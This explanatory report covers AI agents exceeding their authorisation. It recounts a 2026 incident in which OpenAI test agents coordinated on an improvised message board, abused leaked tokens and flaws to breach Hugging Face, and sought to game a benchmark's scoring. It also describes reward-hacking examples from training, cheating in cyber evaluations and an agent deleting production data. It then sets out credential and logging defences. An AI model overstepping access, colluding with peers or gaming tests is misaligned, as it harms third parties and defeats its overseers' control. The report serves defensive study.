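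Behavioural defences are much weaker against someone who keeps trying. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that frontier models still follow injected instructions.

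Detecting attacks would also miss many crossings. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 6,864 trials of agents on everyday tasks and found that the agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of them. On matched tasks, agents did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of trials) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0%) than those that did not (21.6%), perhaps because asking helps or because more cautious agents are more likely to ask.

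A company also can't rely on the model to apply the access rules itself. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models on database permissions and found that they allowed some forbidden requests and refused some permitted ones. An ordinary database with correct access rules makes neither mistake.

Structural defences limit what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do, but they depend on those rules and cannot judge purpose. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor outside the model that lets an agent pass on only part of its own authority. One model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 attacked runs and another did so in 44 of 45, and the monitor blocked every proposal. But the paper also proves that a monitor of this kind, which ignores content, cannot prevent a leak through a destination that the agent may use and an outsider can read.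 If Harbour's agent may email suppliers, limiting its scope to Harbour won't stop it from sending one of them Harbour's guest list.

For the choice of tenant, though, a structural limit is usually better, because the correct tenant is a simple fact that the software can get from the user. A manager who wants to compare two hotels can select both before she asks, so the model no longer has to decide whether to believe her. The model's good behaviour is still useful within the limit, such as when it decides what belongs in an email.

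## How have agents run by outside parties got into companies' systems?

An agent run by an outside party has no right to access a company's systems, so it needs a credential that belongs to someone who does. The best documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing started with tokens that strangers had left on the internet, and within three days they held credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems.

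Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible or which model they used. Four days later, OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' side of the intrusion comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from a separate inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

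### What the agents were supposed to do

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a flag, a secret string that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in containers without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products.

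About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not plan to release it. The rest ran on the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents all got software packages from the same internal service and discovered they could leave each other messages there. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

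The agents first misused one of OpenAI's own credentials. Many test workloads shared this credential for the package service, so it did not distinguish one agent's access from another's. In late June, agents used a flaw in the service to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. OpenAI withdrew the credential and blocked the flaw after the agents overloaded the service in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. On 8 July, agents found another unknown flaw in the same service and used it to reach the internet.

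### From leaked tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

The agents then moved from one organisation to the next. The table follows OpenAI's timeline, which uses Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in July | What the agents used | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A leaked credential for one user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | A place to keep tools and stolen credentials |
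| 9 | A public application, with no login, that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running | Control of that customer's container, which had internet access |
| 10 | 14 Hugging Face users' tokens, found in a public dataset | The ability to upload datasets |
| 11, early morning | An uploaded dataset that exploited a file-reading flaw | Production credentials from the worker that processed it |
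| 11, afternoon | A second flaw, which ran part of a dataset's settings as code | Code running on one worker, and eventually on 41 |
| 11 and 12 | Service account tokens and other secrets from the workers | Full control of at least one machine, and access to several clusters |
| 12 and 13 | Keys for Hugging Face's private network, file storage and source code | Private files and four private code repositories |

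The first three steps required no flaw in Hugging Face's systems. People had published working credentials, and the agents searched for and tested them. One agent posted the 14 tokens on the message board, so later agents did not have to find them again. A leaked token is dangerous only if someone finds it before its owner revokes it, which is more likely when hundreds of agents share what they find.

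Hugging Face displays the first rows of many datasets on its website, so its systems have to open files that strangers upload. The worker processes that open them were part of the production system and held credentials in environment variables, as developers' machines often do. The agents' dataset made a worker return these variables instead of ordinary data. This weakness in Hugging Face's systems did not depend on a language model. Build pipelines that run code from outsiders' pull requests have a similar weakness.

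Hugging Face runs its programs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. An agent that controlled one worker used the worker's service account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the clusters. It used this secret to list about 54 destinations and get a read-only administrator's view of one cluster. Other agents started their own programs in two connected clusters. According to OpenAI, it took under 13 hours to get from the first code on one worker to administrative access across several clusters.

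The agents also read another tenant's data. They had taken material that Hugging Face used to sign tokens for its internal storage, and they used it to forge a token that the storage service accepted. This let them download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. Baig and colleagues recommend a design that relies on signed tokens to keep tenants apart, but signatures don't provide that protection once an intruder has the signing key. A database filter would also have accepted the forged token.

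Another stolen key let the agents add the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's private network, where it could reach source code that was not accessible from the public internet. On 13 July, they changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and made the build pipeline run code that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release.

### How far the intrusion went

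Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, partly from logs it recovered from the outside container, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected the campaign's length to about four and a half days, with the agents inside its systems for about two and a half of them, so the 17,600 actions include preparation elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face said most of the actions failed, so the number is a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage.

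| Organisation | What the agents reached | What was not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 workers, parts of several clusters, many internal credentials, four code repositories, five customer datasets and some records of search queries | All other customers' models, datasets, applications and packages, according to Hugging Face |
| Modal | One customer's container | The platform and its isolation, according to Modal |
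| Organization 1 | One user's account | Other data and systems, as far as OpenAI could find |
| OpenAI | Research infrastructure, including 956 stored secrets | Customer data and products, according to OpenAI |

Most of these assurances come from the organisation whose systems were at risk, and Wijk and colleagues' inquiry did not cover the extent of the compromise. The claim about Modal is easy to believe, because the agents entered through an application that one customer had left open. They compromised that customer's container, but would have needed a separate flaw to reach other customers' containers.

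Hugging Face's count of five datasets covers only customer content. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also obtained production database credentials, tokens for the company's messaging platform and dozens of keys for other companies' services, which could have given them access to much more. The small number of datasets therefore reflects what the agents were looking for, and is little evidence of how well Hugging Face's controls contained them.

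Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents sent to the cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. But the agents did start programs in the clusters and edit a repository. They also passed information through public datasets on Hugging Face, and one GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI does not say whether anyone else downloaded the rows.

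The intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key, and code for using it, that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. They created a new administrator credential for themselves, took control of a cluster and read the 956 secrets. OpenAI says this was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. Still, the later agents did not need to steal the key again, which shows that a stolen key can remain usable after the agent that stole it is gone.

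### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find answers. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag without attacking the program. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face of other ExploitGym runs, showing how to get past this check.

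OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, without attacking Hugging Face.

The account by Wijk and colleagues is better evidence of motive than Hugging Face's inference because they had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote as they worked. They also describe its limits at length. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the analysis. Some agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators found that its analysis contained mistakes and often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. OpenAI chose the scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

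The remedy depends on what the agents were looking for. If they had been seeking only the answers, keeping the answers off the internet would have removed their reason to enter. Agents seeking information about how their work will be judged could have a reason to enter many more systems.

### Why did they go beyond their task?

One explanation is that the tests were faulty. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 700 tasks made up 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

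(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to join the board, but some of the effect may come from the extra time agents spend on tasks they cannot solve. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could reason. It is also unclear how many tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates 30% to 40%, but models have together solved all but 22%. Either the estimate is too high or models got some of the correct answers in unintended ways.

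Another explanation is that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI found examples in its training records. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the place where the library was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly.

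OpenAI reports that such probing became more common during one of the internal model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The model had also trained while an earlier message board and an unintended route to the internet were available, so it may have learned behaviour similar to what it later showed.

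These trends would appear if training rewards taught the model to exploit its surroundings, but also if the model had always tended to try this and was getting better at it. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry did not cover training, so the reward explanation rests on OpenAI's own review. GPT-5.6 Sol's small share of the attack doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched.

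There is little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case misunderstood what was in bounds. The instructions limited each agent to the specified vulnerability, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. These agents expected the attack to help the others on the board, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

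The agents developed their own idea of who could authorise what. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared work. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one agent that had obtained cloud credentials reasoned that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It treated the absence of an objection from other agents as permission, although neither those agents nor OpenAI could authorise access to a third party's systems.

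The message board probably made a great difference too. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised board. Many of the 700 participants followed an example or an assignment from another agent, so they did not each decide independently to attack a company.

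The formula for the use of found credentials also applies here. Faulty tests and exposed credentials raised P(R), the chance that the situation would arise. Training and encouragement from other agents probably raised P(U | R), the chance that an agent would take advantage of it. To measure each probability, researchers would have to run the same model on solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a message board. Outsiders can't do this with the internal model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

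### Similar behaviour in other tests

OpenAI's agents have gone outside a test, and Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives rates between 8% and 14%, which the institute treats as minimum figures. Cheating often meant attacking the wrong system. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in about half of the runs in which it cheated, or roughly 4% to 7% of all its runs if its cheating rate was within the reported range.

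These rates come from tests in which a model is told to attack something, so a company cannot use them to estimate how often an agent that sorts invoices would do the same. A system other than the intended target may also be another part of the test environment, which is far less serious than if it were a stranger's server.

### Agents that criminals direct

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July without anyone at OpenAI wanting them to. But when a criminal directs an agent to break in, the agent is following instructions. Training it to better respect the intentions of the person directing it would not prevent the intrusion, although the model might still refuse to help.

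Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays the security company Sysdig's account of an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The intruder got in through a known flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing and running data analyses, on a machine that was open to the internet. Sysdig described the attack as "AI-agent-led" from that point on. The machine held two cloud credentials. The agent used them from 11 internet addresses and retrieved a private login key from the victim's store of secrets. It then copied data from a database, less than an hour after the intrusion began.

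Zero Hunt says this looks like the first real case of an agent continuing an attack after the initial break-in. Whether it is the first depends on how one classifies February's hackerbot-claw campaign, in which the attacker was apparently also an agent. In both cases, outsiders have to infer the agent's role from the traces it left, because victims normally can't read a criminal's agent's reasoning the way OpenAI could read its own agents' reasoning.

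The two kinds of intrusion can look the same to the victim. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before OpenAI came forward, and in its first disclosure it compared the attack to the criminal scenario that the security industry had predicted. The path through credentials was also similar, since a machine open to outsiders held a cloud credential that led to further secrets. The main difference was that the agents stopped at five datasets about a benchmark, when a criminal would have had little reason to stop there.

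The law may treat someone who sends an agent to steal data differently from a company whose agents went further than it wanted. The main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentional or knowing access, which is easier to show in the first case. Schneier on Security asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet.

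### What carries over to ordinary companies

An ordinary company's own agents are much less likely to carry out a similar attack than those in OpenAI's test, because their tasks usually do not involve breaking into software. They also run on released models with the developer's safeguards in place, and seldom work for days on a problem they cannot solve.

OpenAI measured part of this difference. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models, and it does not give the original rate. If that rate were 5%, for example,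 a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 run in 2,000. That would reassure a company that runs an agent a few times a day more than one that runs it thousands of times.

Milder incidents already occur in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, copied a user's access tokens to restart a stalled job. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities for AI developers, warns in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* that standard security products were not designed for agents as attackers, and that companies that deploy agents without considering this risk may have too little protection. Irregular's business depends on such concerns, but OpenAI's experience supports the narrower point that an agent can escape through an internal service.

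The agents' reduced safeguards don't make the Hugging Face incident less relevant to other companies, because a company can't choose which safeguards an outsider's agent has. Like Hugging Face, many companies process files from strangers, keep credentials on the machines that process them, and have employees who have published a working token somewhere. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials, and that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. It recommends familiar remedies, namely limited permissions, short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of software identities.

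Some evidence from the intrusion itself suggests that limited permissions help. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker and took a temporary credential for the underlying machine. The credential let it read details of that machine and of the worker. When the agent tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets, the cluster denied it access. Another agent got much further from a different worker because it had a service account token that could read the secret for managing clusters. Both agents had broken in through the same flaw, but the credentials they found had different permissions.

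## Can credentials be issued so that they do not work across a boundary?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's workers found credentials with different permissions, but each one worked for an intruder. A company can limit how long its credentials last, what they permit, where they work and who can use them. These limits make the credentials less useful to an intruder, or to the company's own agent when it strays from its task, but they don't stop an agent from misusing a credential that the company issued correctly.

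### Why a bearer token works for whoever holds it

Most access tokens issued under OAuth are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, according to Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*. The service that receives a bearer token checks that it is genuine, has not expired and has a scope that covers the request. The service does not check who sent the token, so a token that an agent finds in a file works as well for the agent as for its owner.

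Campbell and colleagues say that bearer tokens are safe only under certain assumptions, including that each token works at one service and for one specific scope. The token in the PocketOS deletion had a far broader scope than its purpose required. Kaplan, in *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data*, adds that it was not restricted to staging and "functioned wherever it was accepted". Kaplan works in marketing at Aembit, which sells access controls for software.

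### Short lifetimes

An expiry time limits how long a stolen token is useful. Suppose a token lasts T minutes, someone copies it at a random moment in that time, and they need d minutes to use it. If d is less than T, the chance that the token still works is

1 − d/T.

If a one-hour token is stolen at a random point in its lifetime, a thief who needs 15 minutes to use it has a 75% chance of doing so before it expires. The same thief has no chance with a five-minute token. In the Cline case, the intruder used the npm token eight days after Cline tried to replace it, so a one-hour token would have expired long before.

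If an agent uses a token as soon as it finds it, d is almost zero and the chance is close to 100% for either lifetime. By Crane's account, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A short lifetime would have helped there only because the token had been sitting in a file and would already have expired.

Short access token lifetimes also do little if a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens, is stored with the access token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. It also requires the server that issues tokens to replace refresh tokens regularly for applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those on a user's own device. A stolen refresh token stops working after the next replacement, unless the thief uses it first.

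### Narrow scopes

A token that covered only web domains would have blocked the PocketOS deletion, however quickly the agent found it. But a scope usually describes a type of access, such as reading email, and does not specify where the token works. If an application requests one token for several services, the token permits every requested action at every one of them:

permissions = scopes × services.

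Suppose an agent has to read reservations and write payment records. A single token with "read" and "write" scopes for both services would also let it change reservations and read payments. Two separate tokens, one for reading reservations and one for writing payment records, would avoid this.

Even a well-chosen scope is broader than most tasks. Permission to read Harbour's reservations covers every guest who has ever booked there, but the manager may want only the number of rooms sold this weekend.

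### Tokens that work at one service or for one tenant

RFC 8707, a standard by Campbell and colleagues, lets an application specify where it will use a token. The application sends the address of the service it wants to use to the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The authorization server writes that address into the token as its audience, and any other service should then refuse the token. This stops a dishonest service from receiving a token and using it elsewhere.

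A token's audience can include the tenant. If each hotel has its own address within the reservations service, a token for Harbour's address is invalid at Hill's. Campbell and colleagues recommend this for shared services, so that one tenant cannot use a token to reach another's resources.

The protection works only if the authorization server supports the feature and the receiving service checks the audience. A token can also have several audiences, in which case any service that receives it can use it at the others. And if the manager granted access to both Harbour and Hill, the refresh token covers both, even when the current access token works only for Harbour. An agent that holds the refresh token may be able to use it to get an access token for Hill.

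### Tokens tied to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes a way to tie a token to the application that requested it. The application creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server links the token to the public key. For each request, the application signs a short proof with its private key, and the service verifies the proof before accepting the token.

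If a token is tied to a private key, a copy taken from a log or a model's context is useless without that key. This would protect against much of the accidental exposure in agent skills, where scripts print tokens but have no reason to print keys. It gives less protection when an agent runs on the same machine as the application, because the agent may be able to read the private key or get the application to sign a request. It also would not have stopped the agents that forged a Hugging Face token, because they had material for signing new tokens and could presumably have tied one to a key of their own.

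### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

When an agent acts for a user, the service can treat the agent as the user or as a separate party. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls the first impersonation and the second delegation. Under impersonation, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. A delegation token names the user as its subject, whose rights it carries, and the agent as its actor, which uses those rights.

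Suppose the manager of Harbour, Hill and Meadow selects Harbour in the booking software's menu and asks the agent how many rooms it has sold. The software gets a delegated token as follows:

1. The manager logs in and receives a token from the identity provider. It can include a statement that the agent may act for her.
2. The software sends the authorization server her token, the agent's own token, and Harbour's address in the reservations service.
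3. The authorization server verifies the software's identity and both tokens, and checks that its policy allows this agent to act for her.
4. It issues a new token that names them both.
5. The software gives the agent only the new token.

The table compares this token with one for a shared service account.

| Part of the token | Shared service account | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The booking software's service account | The manager |
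| Actor | None | The booking agent |
| Audience | All the company's internal services | Harbour's address in the reservations service |
| Scope | Read and change all records | Read reservations |
| Expiry | One year after issue | Five minutes after issue |

The next table shows what happens when someone tries to use each token outside the manager's request.

| Attempt | Shared service account | Delegated access |
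|---|---|---|
| The agent requests reservations from Hill, or from a competitor's hotel | Works, unless another check stops it | Refused, because the audience is wrong |
| The agent sends the token to the payments service | Works | Refused, because the audience is wrong |
| The agent tries to cancel a Harbour booking | Works | Refused, because the scope is too narrow |
| Someone finds the token in a log the next day | Works | Refused, because it has expired |
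| Someone copies the token and uses it elsewhere within five minutes | Works | Works, unless the token is tied to a key |
| The agent reads every Harbour reservation when it needs only a total | Works | Works |

The last row covers misuse of a correctly issued token. Every part of the token is still valid, and no field records that the manager wanted only one number.

The audience check also can't make up for a missing tenant filter in the service at that address, so the database still has to restrict access to the tenant's own data.

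The software must make the exchange itself, because the authorization server would probably issue the agent a token for Hill if the agent could ask for one.

Companies also have to set up delegation deliberately, because without a token for the agent, the exchange can only produce impersonation. The exchange also does not link the new token to the old one, so if the company revokes the manager's token, the agent's may keep working until it expires. This matters much more for a token that lasts a year than for one that lasts five minutes.

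Delegation becomes less reliable when one agent passes work to another. The token can list earlier actors, but Jones and colleagues say that a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. If an untrustworthy agent asks a trusted one to fetch Harbour's bookings, the service considers only the manager and the trusted agent. In a June 2026 draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues point out that the standard also has no common rules for preserving or validating the list of actors, and they propose some.

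### Brokers that keep the secret from the agent

A broker is a separate program that holds the credential and makes calls for the agent. The agent sends the broker a request without the credential. The broker checks the agent's identity and the company's rules, adds the credential, calls the service and returns the result. Because the agent never has the credential, it cannot print it, send it to a model provider or try it at another service.

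The agent can still ask the broker for something its task does not require. A broker with one key that works for every hotel could become a confused deputy if it took the hotel's name from the agent's request. The broker should instead get the user and the hotel from a delegated token. It also has to run where the agent cannot read its memory or files, and it should remove any credentials from a service's replies.

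Project Navi, a company that replied to NIST's consultation, proposes such a design for agents that write software. The design puts the agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged actions in three separate containers, and treats the agent as untrusted. The proposal is not evidence that the design works in practice.

A broker also gathers many credentials in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Agents may attack such an internal service, as OpenAI's agents did with the company's package service. A company that moves its secrets into a broker therefore has to protect the broker better than it protected the files that used to hold them.

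### What MCP requires

The July 2026 MCP rules include several of these limits. An application must name the server where it will use a token, and an MCP server must refuse any token issued for another service. If the server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token and must not pass on the one it received.

If the reservations server forwarded the manager's token to the payments service, the payments service would have to accept tokens issued for a different service for the request to work. Anyone who stole such a token from the reservations server could then use it for payments too. With a separate token for each service, a theft from one server exposes less.

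However, these rules apply only to servers that use MCP's authorization system. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), an earlier version of the specification, makes that system optional and advises against using it for local servers, which run on the user's own machine. A glossary by Zuplo, which sells API management tools, indicates that authorization is still optional in the July version. A developer can therefore follow MCP and still put a static key in a configuration file.

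### Standards and products for agent identity

NIST's work covers the wider question of how a company should identify its agents. Its February concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under the principles, each agent has its own identity, which a company can trace to whoever launched the agent. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. Delegated tokens fit these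 principles well, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

NIST plans to build example systems with commercial products and publish a practical guide. The project would help with agents that a company runs itself. Its initial scope, set out by Booth and colleagues, excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

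McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a user and an agent across different kinds of token, or to classify what kind of party the actor is. One company's service might therefore misread a token from another company, or fail to recognise that the actor is an agent. The proposal is an individual draft, so it may change or never be adopted.

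The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people expect finer control over agents than current access systems can provide. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published guidance on the same subject in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

The main identity providers already sell products for agents. In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in a company's directory. In June, Okta announced Cross App Access, which lets a company use its identity provider to control which applications an agent can connect to. If each agent has its own identity, a company can disable one without disrupting the others. But an administrator can still give an agent with its own identity the same broad access as a shared service account.

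### How widely companies use these methods

Static keys still appear to be common, but the available figures do not show how many companies use delegated tokens. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which static keys were about six times as common as OAuth, though published code may differ from what companies run. The other figures come without a sample size.

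| Finding | Source and sample | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 74% of organisations say that agents often end up with more access than necessary | A Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by Kaplan without a sample size | Aembit commissioned it and sells a remedy |
| 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish human from non-human activity | The same survey | The same |
| 4% of authorization servers let applications register themselves automatically | Obsidian Security, cited without a sample size in AuthZed's *MCP and OAuth 2.1* | Measures one optional feature, and both companies sell security products |

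The survey figures are people's opinions of their own organisations, and 74% of 50 respondents would be much weaker evidence than 74% of 5,000.

The 4% figure is easy to misread, because a server without automatic registration may still work with MCP. Automatic registration lets an agent's application connect to a service without an administrator setting it up first, but the July MCP rules also cover another way for an application to identify itself. AuthZed says that the lack of automatic registration pushes developers towards unsafe workarounds. A token's scope and audience can constrain an agent when services check them, so AuthZed is too pessimistic in saying that a token "only proves identity" and cannot constrain what an agent does.

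### Objections

Short-lived tokens are inconvenient for long tasks. An agent that works for eight hours with five-minute tokens needs 96 of them, and the user may have logged off long before the end. Jones and colleagues allow a refresh token in such cases, but if the agent holds it, the company has effectively brought back the long-lived credential. The software or a broker can instead keep the refresh token and give the agent a new access token every few minutes. Each renewal also gives the company a chance to stop the agent, for example if the manager has left. However, an outage of the authorization server would interrupt the task.

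Another serious objection is that narrow scopes break legitimate work, because nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. Narrow scopes could even increase misuse, because an agent with a narrow token is refused more often, and each time it may use another key within reach. A company that narrows its tokens should therefore remove other usable keys from the agent's environment at the same time.

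When an agent needs more access, it can ask the user to approve a broader token that lasts a few minutes. People tend to approve frequent requests without much scrutiny, as the 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code suggests. It may be better to let agents read freely within one tenant and require approval only for deletions, payments and access to other tenants. Agents could then read more than they need, but people would have fewer requests to review and might review them more carefully.

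Many older systems accept only a static key and ignore any subject, actor or audience. A broker can hold the key and accept short-lived, delegated tokens from the agent, but it has to enforce the limits that the old system lacks. For PocketOS, for example, a broker could have held the Railway token and passed on only requests to add or remove web domains. The token would still have been able to delete the database, but the agent would not have had the token.

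## What traces does a crossing leave, and how well can they be read?

Even a five-minute token for one hotel lets an agent read bookings that its task does not need. To find out whether this happened, a company has to check the logs of the systems the agent used. Each system keeps its log for its own purposes, and few logs show what the agent was supposed to be doing.

### Where the evidence is

| Source | What it records | What it often leaves out | A crossing it could show |
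|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in records | Who logged in, when, and from where | Everything after the login, and any use of a static key, which needs no login | Someone using a stolen password from an unfamiliar place |
| Cloud audit logs | Requests to create, change or delete resources, and the identity behind each one | Reads of stored data | A service account creating a powerful new program |
| Application logs | Whatever the developers chose to record, such as who opened a booking | Which tenant the user was working in, and which rows came back | A read of Hill's bookings during work on Harbour |
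| Pipeline logs | The event that started a job, its steps, their timing and their printed output | What a step's code did without printing anything | An outsider's issue leading to an unexpected command |
| Network records | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The contents, which are usually encrypted | A large transfer to a new address |
| The agent's record of tool calls | Each call, its arguments and its result | What a script did once the agent had started it | A search for keys after a refusal |
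| Decoy credentials | Any use of a fake key | Everything done with real keys | An agent trying keys that it has found |

The PocketOS deletion shows why one source of evidence is rarely enough. The agent used a static token, so there was no login to record. The cloud provider's log could show only a valid request to delete a volume, made with a token that permitted it. Only the agent's record of tool calls would show it searching for the token, as Crane described.

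Cloud services often do not log reads of stored data unless the customer turns this on, because reads are so numerous that the records are expensive to keep. The absence of a log entry for a file therefore does not show that nobody opened it.

Network records can fill part of this gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July read one of its internal databases. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, network records ruled out bulk extraction. They are less useful for detecting small thefts. If each of Hill's 9,000 reservations is 200 bytes, the whole set is 1.8 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. The destination may not look suspicious either. As noze points out, the agents sent data through public file-sharing sites and public datasets, which filters that block disreputable addresses let through.

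Pipeline logs can preserve evidence that is no longer in the repository. OpenAI says its agents changed a private Hugging Face repository and triggered the repository's pipeline from a draft pull request. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. Both may be right, because the pull request's branch no longer existed after the attack, so a review of the repository's contents at that point would not have found it. The pipeline's log of the run could still show that the branch had existed.

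### Two entries that look the same

A valid credential used within its scope produces a normal log entry. Suppose the manager of Harbour, Hill and Meadow opens Hill's bookings herself. Two minutes later she selects Harbour and asks the agent how many rooms it has sold, and the agent reads Hill's bookings by mistake. The software sends the agent's request under her account. An ordinary application log might contain these two invented entries:

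| Field | Entry made by the manager | Entry made by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:07 | 10:16:31 |
| Account | The manager's | The manager's |
| Action | Read reservations | Read reservations |
| Tenant | Hill | Hill |
| Rows returned | 212 | 212 |
| Result | Allowed | Allowed |

Apart from the time, nothing separates them. An investigator would need several more fields to tell which read was the agent's and whether it belonged to the task:

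| Added field | Entry made by the manager | Entry made by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | None | The booking agent |
| Hotel selected in the software | Hill | Harbour |
| Request that led to the read | None | "How many rooms has Harbour sold this weekend?" |
| What the agent read just before | None | A supplier's PDF |
| Approval | None needed | None |

The actor shows that an agent made the second read. The selected hotel shows that the read went outside the session, and judging by the request, the manager probably did not want it. The investigator can check the PDF for planted instructions, though the fact that the agent read it just before the mistake does not prove that it was the cause.

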